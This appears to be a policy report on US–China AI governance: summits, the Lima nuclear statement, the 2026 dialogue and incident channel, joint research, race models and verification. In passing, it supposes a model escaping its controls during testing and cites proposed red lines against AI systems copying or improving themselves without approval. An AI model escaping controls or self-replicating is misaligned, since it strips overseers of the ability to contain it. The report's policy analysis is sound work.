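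The summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, with an advisory panel drawn from about 30 countries, including the United States and China. But China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It was also absent from the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States convened that November.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed in California to start government talks on AI. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. According to their separate summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods. The delegations had not met again when Biden left office in January 2025.

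Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one specific point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). China's official summary used nearly the same words.

The 2024 agreement not to give AI control over nuclear weapons was about the easiest one available. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), so neither president had to change his military's plans. Before Biden and Xi met in California a year earlier, Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably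 agree" on it. The agreement still took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

The statement did not define human control. If a president has five minutes to approve a launch that software recommends, a human makes the decision, but the software may have largely determined it. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping humans in control. The principle still has some value, because states have considered automating such decisions before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, and think weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground might be tempted to copy it.

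### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments did little with the Lima statement for the next 18 months. Trump took office in January 2025, and the two countries spent that spring in a trade war. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Chinese analysts had told the South China Morning Post before the visit that the leaders might also set up channels for military AI risks or discuss the Lima statement in more detail.

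Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results instead of a joint text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. Both lists include a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

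The Chinese list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In November 2025, the American defence secretary had already announced an agreement to set up military channels, according to *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025).

On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to use the channel to warn each other of serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,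 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Those details matter because "incident" could cover many kinds of events. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down an American hospital, Washington might expect a warning from Beijing, but the developer might know nothing about the attack. If an American company's model escaped its controls during testing, the company might not want to tell its own government, let alone China's.

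### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military AI. Official summaries leave a lot out, so Xi may have agreed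 to what Bessent described, but only the American account of the agreement is public.

Bessent also gave two different standards. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

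The leaders also disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A separate session of the AI dialogue was due that month, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention it. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

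### Declarations and votes in wider forums

In multilateral forums, the two countries often took the same side in 2023 and 2024, and again in 2026, though in 2026 this mostly meant that both declined to join agreements.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | Joined |
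| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| Two UN resolutions on civilian AI, March and July 2024 | Co-sponsored both | Co-sponsored both |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Did not join |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | Did not join | Joined |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
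| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |

None of these texts is legally binding. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of about 100 countries adopted the blueprint from the Seoul military summit, which included a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China refused, yet Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima two months later. His government presumably objected to another part of the blueprint, to the wording of the pledge, or to making it in a forum organised by American allies.

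The American refusals are also hard to explain by rivalry with China alone. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned about authoritarian governments using AI, but his main complaint was that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. China signed the Paris statement, while Britain, an American ally, did not. The Trump administration has also distanced itself from international bodies on subjects unrelated to AI.

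At A Coruña in Spain, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on responsible military AI, but the United States and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China sent a foreign ministry arms control official, who promoted its idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence." Without the two leading developers, the declaration has little practical effect on the rivalry, though it may influence what other armies buy.

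Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). American companies could sign without their government, so the Call may still affect how some leading models are tested, but Chinese developers did not sign.

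Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He will have trouble getting American support. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while China voted in favour.

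China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Beijing presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules, but it would also give China more say over those rules. The two governments are therefore competing over both the technology and who runs international cooperation, and a developing country may have to choose between American and Chinese offers, each with a promise of safe AI.

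### Meetings outside government

Scientists and former officials have kept meeting through most of these disputes. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on AI and security since October 2019. That work has continued through the pandemic, two changes of US president and several rounds of chip controls. In 2023, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, according to the Financial Times.

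Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants called for "red lines" for AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval and on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The group met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Its proposals are far more specific than anything the US and Chinese governments have signed, partly because the participants do not have to carry them out.

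More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip by three people for talks on loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable for humans to oversee. One visitor used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, another explained technical ways to monitor advanced systems, and the third discussed national security.

It is hard to tell how much these unofficial meetings achieve. The 2024 nuclear statement came after years of unofficial discussion of military AI, which may well have helped. But no public document traces the statement to those discussions, and officials had obvious reasons to think of the idea themselves. The meetings are evidence that rivalry has not stopped people from talking, but weaker evidence that talking has changed either government's policy.

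### Do disputes over technology stop the talks?

New export controls and spying disputes have not reliably ended cooperation between the United States and China. Talks have sometimes stopped soon afterward, but at other times the two governments have reached agreements within weeks. Disputes over Taiwan have also interrupted talks on subjects other than AI.

| Date | Dispute | What happened to cooperation |
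|---|---|---|
| **Technology or spying soured it** | | |
| February 2023 | A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States | The US secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing |
| May 2024 | American limits on Chinese AI | China protested in Geneva, and no second round took place |
| December 2024 | New chip controls and fear of losing technology | The governments renewed their science agreement but left out AI |
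| **It advanced anyway** | | |
| October 2023 | The US tightened its chip controls | Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later and agreed to start AI talks |
| September 2026 | US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation | Both agreed to the dialogue and incident channel 17 days later |
| October–November 2026 | Both governments proposed new controls, and the US restricted chip rentals | The Shenzhen meeting went ahead |
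| **Taiwan interrupted it** | | |
| August 2022 | The Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | China cancelled several military talks, and the leaders agreed to resume them only in November 2023 |
| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended talks on nuclear arms control |

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk despite their rivalry over AI. The American rule on chip rentals took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the spying allegations involving Jensen Huang did not come up at the meeting. Two weeks before the September summit, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

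The Geneva talks are the best evidence for the opposite view, but why they ended is uncertain. China complained there about American restrictions, which shows that the restrictions soured the discussion. But two months later Beijing suspended separate nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, and that November Americans elected a new president. Any of these could explain why the delegations never met again.

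These eight cases are enough to reject the claim that new controls always end talks, but far too few to show how much controls reduce the chance of an agreement. The cases are also not independent, because the same few leaders made most of the decisions. The list includes only talks that took place or broke down in public, so it leaves out any that officials never proposed because they expected a refusal.

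Good relations can also lead to both fewer export controls and more talks. Around the May 2026 summit, both governments eased some export restrictions while they began setting up new institutions, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The easing may have helped the talks, or both may have followed from the leaders' wish for a calmer year.

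Counting meetings can also hide a loss of substance, because the rivalry might leave the two governments meeting as often as before but unwilling to share anything useful. The clearest sign of this is the science agreement that the United States and China first signed in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and they renewed it that December for another five years. The new version covers basic research but excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, where a shared understanding of the risks would now be most useful.

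### What happened to joint research

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants rather than theft. The department ended the programme in February 2022, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

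The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018, asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign ties. By 2023, more than 100 of about 250 scientists under investigation had lost their jobs, according to the journal *Science*. Most of them were Asian, and most of the cases involved China.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined how these inquiries affected other scientists. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes over time in two groups of American life scientists: those who had previously written papers with colleagues in China and those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the productivity of scientists with co-authors in China fell relative to that of the comparison group, especially in fields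 that depended heavily on NIH money.

The pandemic may explain part of this result. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, longer than most countries, so American researchers with partners in China may have lost more visits and joint experiments than those with partners in Europe. The larger effect in NIH-funded fields suggests that the investigations mattered too, since there is no obvious reason why the border closure would have hurt those fields more.

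*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) examines the China Initiative's effect on Chinese researchers, comparing those who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans. China's closed borders during the pandemic affected both groups, so they distort this comparison less. After the Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second group's. The decline was larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Researchers who had worked with Americans also moved away from American co-authors and towards more basic research.

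*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects of the broader rise in US–China tensions on science. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The paper also estimates that hostility towards China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Scientists in China cited American work less, but this did not measurably reduce their average productivity.

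Surveys suggest that fear was one reason. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had considered leaving the country. These percentages are consistent with the publication data but are weaker evidence, because worried people may have been more likely to respond and the survey had no comparison group.

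Evidence on AI itself is thinner. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual rate in that period. Because this slowdown was measured over a single pandemic year, its cause is unclear. AlShebli and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and found that papers by joint American and Chinese teams had more impact than comparable papers involving only one of the two countries. Such teams remained rare, though, and the study did not measure the China Initiative's effect on them.

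No published study appears to isolate the rivalry's effect on AI safety research. Results from medicine may not carry over, because AI researchers depend less on NIH grants and more on companies, which have their own reasons to avoid working with a foreign rival. Safety researchers can also read each other's papers without writing any together. The rivalry has probably reduced joint work on AI safety too, since it reduced the supply of students and partnerships more generally, though the size of the effect is unknown.

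### Rivalry as a reason to talk

Some agreements exist only because the two sides are rivals. The United States seeks a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons because a rival could use those weapons against American cities. CNAS argued before the May 2026 summit that Washington and Beijing could agree on ways to prevent military AI accidents without placing "unrealistic constraints" on innovation. Sullivan said similarly in Lima that the nuclear statement showed competitors could still manage risk responsibly.

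The Cold War offers the strongest evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety, since the United States and the Soviet Union did so while far more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today. They agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Neither agreement required trust.

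The American and Chinese record partly fits this pattern. The two countries' most specific results concern nuclear weapons, military decisions and warnings about incidents, all areas where one side's mistake could hurt the other. But these were also promises that required little of either government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that belief in a race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". The agreements so far contain no definitions, inspections or deadlines, which supports that view, although governments that were not rivals might also have avoided binding rules on such a new technology.

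Rivalry may not have been the main motive in 2026 either. The September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Both leaders may have wanted to show worried citizens that they were doing something about AI.

A channel also helps only if people use it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. After American forces shot down the balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues for making a habit of talking before an emergency. The AI incident channel would be most useful during a serious dispute, when either government may be most tempted not to answer.

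## When can rivals cooperate on safety without strengthening each other's militaries?

The United States and China can most safely cooperate on rules for handling dangerous AI and on ways to check that each side follows them, because this work reveals little about how to build better systems. Sharing computers or jointly testing AI for dangerous abilities carries more risk. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to study why rivals neglect safety and whether a larger lead would let the leader take more care.

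### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

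Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning that way is worth just under s − d to the second team, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if:

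s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The most safety the leader can afford is d/e, capped at 1, which matches the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader were more careful than this, it would lose. For example, if it chose safety of 0.5 instead of 0.4 at e = 0.5, the second team could win with safety just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

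### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. At µ = 2, for instance, the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

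| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Ignorance about capability is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead also can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to hurry. More teams usually increase the danger, since the top two are then likely to be closer in capability.

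There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team becomes less likely to win.

### How later models change the result

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. When a race is completely decisive and capabilities are public, their model gives the same formula as the original, d/e.

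In less decisive races, cutting corners gains a team little, and public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge. A country that can see it is far behind may stop competing, while one that only fears it is behind may take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model but does not test it, because the researchers chose it as an illustration.

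The race is also more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that learn over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging country is not very capable, it waits to deploy until it has caught up. If enmity is high and it is fairly close to the leader, it deploys a version it doesn't fully understand. Catching up can therefore reduce the shared risk, whereas in the original model a close race is always the most dangerous.

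The same paper finds that safety improvements can increase the total risk of disaster. If a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, both countries may leave it unused. If research cuts that chance to 15%, both may deploy it, and the total risk goes up. This is less of a concern when countries are already deploying their riskiest systems, because any improvement then makes those systems safer.

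*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that falling behind leads to recklessness. Participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose it more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is modest evidence about states, because governments have far more to lose than people playing a game.

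### How well the models fit the United States and China

Some of the assumptions are reasonable. The United States and China are rivals, the gap between their best public models is small, and a serious accident with AI could harm both. Each side also has partial knowledge of the other, since it can test the other's public models but not the ones developers keep private.

Neither country competes as a single team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as well as with DeepSeek and Alibaba, and an American company might cut corners on safety to keep up with a domestic rival. In that case, better relations with China would not remove the pressure. Governments also want prestige, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies as a theme in comparisons with the space race. Prestige might keep a country competing after it had lost any chance of a military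 advantage.

The models also rest on the assumption that the race has a finish line. If AI instead improves gradually and rivals copy each advance within months, a country loses much less by coming second. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach a finish line.

Finally, in the original model, every precaution slows development. Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, for example by reducing uncertainty about liability. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, so it may not apply to AI. But some safety work does improve AI products. For example, developers use human feedback to train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and the same method makes them more helpful.

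Nobody can measure a lead or enmity on the model's scale, so the formula can show how the two interact but cannot predict the chance of an actual disaster.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Supporters of export controls sometimes argue that a larger American lead would give developers time to make AI safe. The argument needs four premises:

1. Controls keep Chinese developers further behind than they would otherwise be.
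2. The extra lead lasts long enough for useful safety work.
3. American developers spend the time on that work.
4. China does not respond by taking greater risks.

Critics reply that controls increase hostility, which uses up the time they gain. Their argument has three premises:

1. Controls make each government fear the other's victory more.
2. That fear makes both less willing to slow down for safety.
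3. The resulting loss of safety is greater than the gain from a larger lead.

In the two-team model, either argument can be right, because controls raise safety only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so that the leader can maintain safety of 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity doesn't change, safety rises to 0.75. If enmity also rises to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5, and if enmity reaches 0.8, safety falls to 0.375.

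The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody knows by how much. Closing one route to a technology may achieve little if others stay open. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyzes this problem for AI models that a developer keeps private. If a country pursues three independent routes, such as theft, distillation and its own research, and each would take three years on average, it can expect the first to succeed after one year. Blocking one route raises the average wait to only 18 months. The same reasoning applies loosely to chips, which Chinese developers can buy, rent, smuggle or make.

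It is also doubtful that the lead will last. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures don't capture the whole gap, but they suggest any extra time would be short.

The weakest premise is that American developers will use their lead time for safety work. In the model, the leader does so automatically because it has no other use for its lead. A real company can use the time to win customers or start on its next AI system, and export controls don't require it to do any safety work.

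The critics' case also has a weak point. Enmity in these models means how bad one side thinks the other's victory would be, not how angry it is. It depends mainly on what that side expects the winner to do, so Chinese officials may resent chip controls without changing their view of life under American dominance. But a country that uses a small lead to restrict its rival gives that rival a reason to fear what it would do with a large one. The diplomatic record is inconclusive, since the two governments have both broken off talks and begun them during disputes over technology.

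Controls could therefore give developers some time to work on safety, and developers would be more likely to use it that way if Washington also required them to. Washington would not need China's agreement to impose that requirement.

### Which safety work could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of joint safety work. The work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper then rates four areas of research against these risks.

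| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Creates chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

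Protocols are written procedures that set out, for example, when a developer should stop training a model or what an incident report should contain. They suit cooperation between rivals best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries can also build on existing work. Western companies have published safety frameworks, and several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a state-linked think tank. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

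Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Verification does little to improve the system, but inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security. A rival that helped design the checking tools could hide a way to cheat in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

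Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. Testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals little of military value, but testing whether it can attack a power grid may require knowledge of the grid's weaknesses. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and their methods can improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks.

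Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. Shared software for running tests is fairly harmless, and the British and Singaporean governments have supported such software. A shared research cluster is riskier because the same chips that test a model for deception could train one for the PLA.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. An area could score well because the work is too general to matter. A shared definition of "AI incident" would reveal almost nothing, but it would prevent accidents only if both sides then reported incidents.

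Research that makes AI more reliable could also make militaries more willing to use it. Chinese military experts have said they don't trust AI enough to use it in combat. Better methods for making models predictable could remove one of the reasons the Chinese and American militaries have for holding back. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that safety advances can make a system easier to deploy, but none of their four areas covers this kind of research directly. Rivals who want to avoid strengthening each other's forces should probably begin with reporting and checking and leave methods for improving models until later.

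### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic ideas about permissive action links with the Soviet Union, a much more hostile rival than China is today. These locks prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks even if Moscow gave nothing in return. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines this and other cases of nuclear cooperation.

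The idea was also easy to share. Early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing how their weapons worked, and a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet Union could build its own version and had strong reasons to use it, so the arrangement needed no inspectors.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It therefore suggests that risk-management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work.

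The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails in several ways. No known device does for AI what a lock does for a warhead. Methods for controlling models are imperfect, and many also make the models more useful. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most AI and give some of it away. Once anyone can download a model, they can remove its safeguards, so a lock would not help.

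Protecting model weights may be the best candidate for this kind of cooperation. Neither government wants terrorists to steal a model that could help them make a biological weapon. The two could share general security standards while keeping their own defences secret. But better security in each country would also keep out the other's spies, so intelligence agencies on both sides might object.

The nuclear example also depended on a wide technical gap, as did the work American and Chinese scientists later began together on nuclear safety. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. In AI the gap is small, so the United States has less to teach and more reason to worry about what it reveals.

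That later cooperation also shows how easily such work can lapse. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND argues that such contacts matter because cooperation in a crisis may depend on specialists who already know each other.

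### Checking an agreement without exposing secrets

A government will hesitate to limit its own AI if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. But full access to the rival's laboratories would reveal the technology that each side wants to protect. The usual solution is to check only one agreed fact. For example, inspectors could ask whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset that both sides already have. The company could answer yes or no without revealing what other data it used, which is a valuable secret.

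The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 worked on this principle. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft instead. The flights could reveal a large build-up of tanks without showing how the tanks worked.

Limits on compute may be the easiest to check, because the largest training runs need very large data centres. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold both American and Chinese rules have used to identify advanced models. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on big sites and spot-check chip shipments.

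Inspectors checking a limit on compute would need to know roughly how many chips each country had. Estimates of the number smuggled into China vary more than fivefold, so a complete count would require Beijing to declare those chips. Washington might then use the declaration to find the smugglers. An agreement would probably have to bar the use of inspection data to enforce export controls, which American politicians would find hard to accept. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same compute, so the two governments would have to revise the limit regularly.

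Cryptography could help verify other claims. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that a particular model had passed a safety test while keeping the weights secret. Such proofs take so much computing that they are hard to use on the largest models. The two sides could also use a sealed computing environment, in which one supplies the model, the other supplies the test questions, and neither sees what the other put in. Both would have to trust the hardware, though, and each would suspect chips made by the other.

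The race models are a reason to reveal as little as possible. If the two countries are close and a small lead could be decisive, publishing exact test scores might make both of them rush. A check that reported only "passed" or "failed" would show whether a developer had kept its promise without showing who was ahead.

None of these methods can verify every promise. Counting chips can't show whether a military unit has fine-tuned an open-weight model for targeting, because fine-tuning takes little compute. It also can't show whether a person really makes the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could itself help monitor arms control agreements, but both governments would first have to trust that AI.

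### Do export rules hinder safety research?

Export rules probably make some joint safety research harder, but most published work can go ahead. American rules generally exempt published information and basic research intended for publication, so an American and a Chinese researcher can usually write a paper together about why an open-weight model deceives its users.

Export controls start to cause difficulties when cooperation involves unpublished technology. A project on secure chips, for instance, might involve controlled designs, and showing them to a Chinese colleague in California could count as an export to China. If the colleague worked for Zhipu, the Entity List could also require a licence for controlled material that other Chinese organisations could receive without one. The rules are most likely to obstruct work on hardware for verifying agreements, which involves this kind of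 technology. Bucknall and colleagues consider that hardware one of the most suitable subjects for cooperation.

Bucknall and colleagues explain that academics may also have to check partners against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. A large university has lawyers for this, but a small safety group may avoid the paperwork by choosing a partner in London rather than in China.

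The size of the rules' effect on joint work is unknown. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. The rules of that period evidently didn't stop joint work, though there might have been more without them. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

China's draft controls would grant automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources. The United States could do something similar by publishing a general licence that covers work on verification and incident reporting but excludes chip designs and model weights. Researchers would then know in advance what they could share, and officials could focus on projects that carry real military risk.
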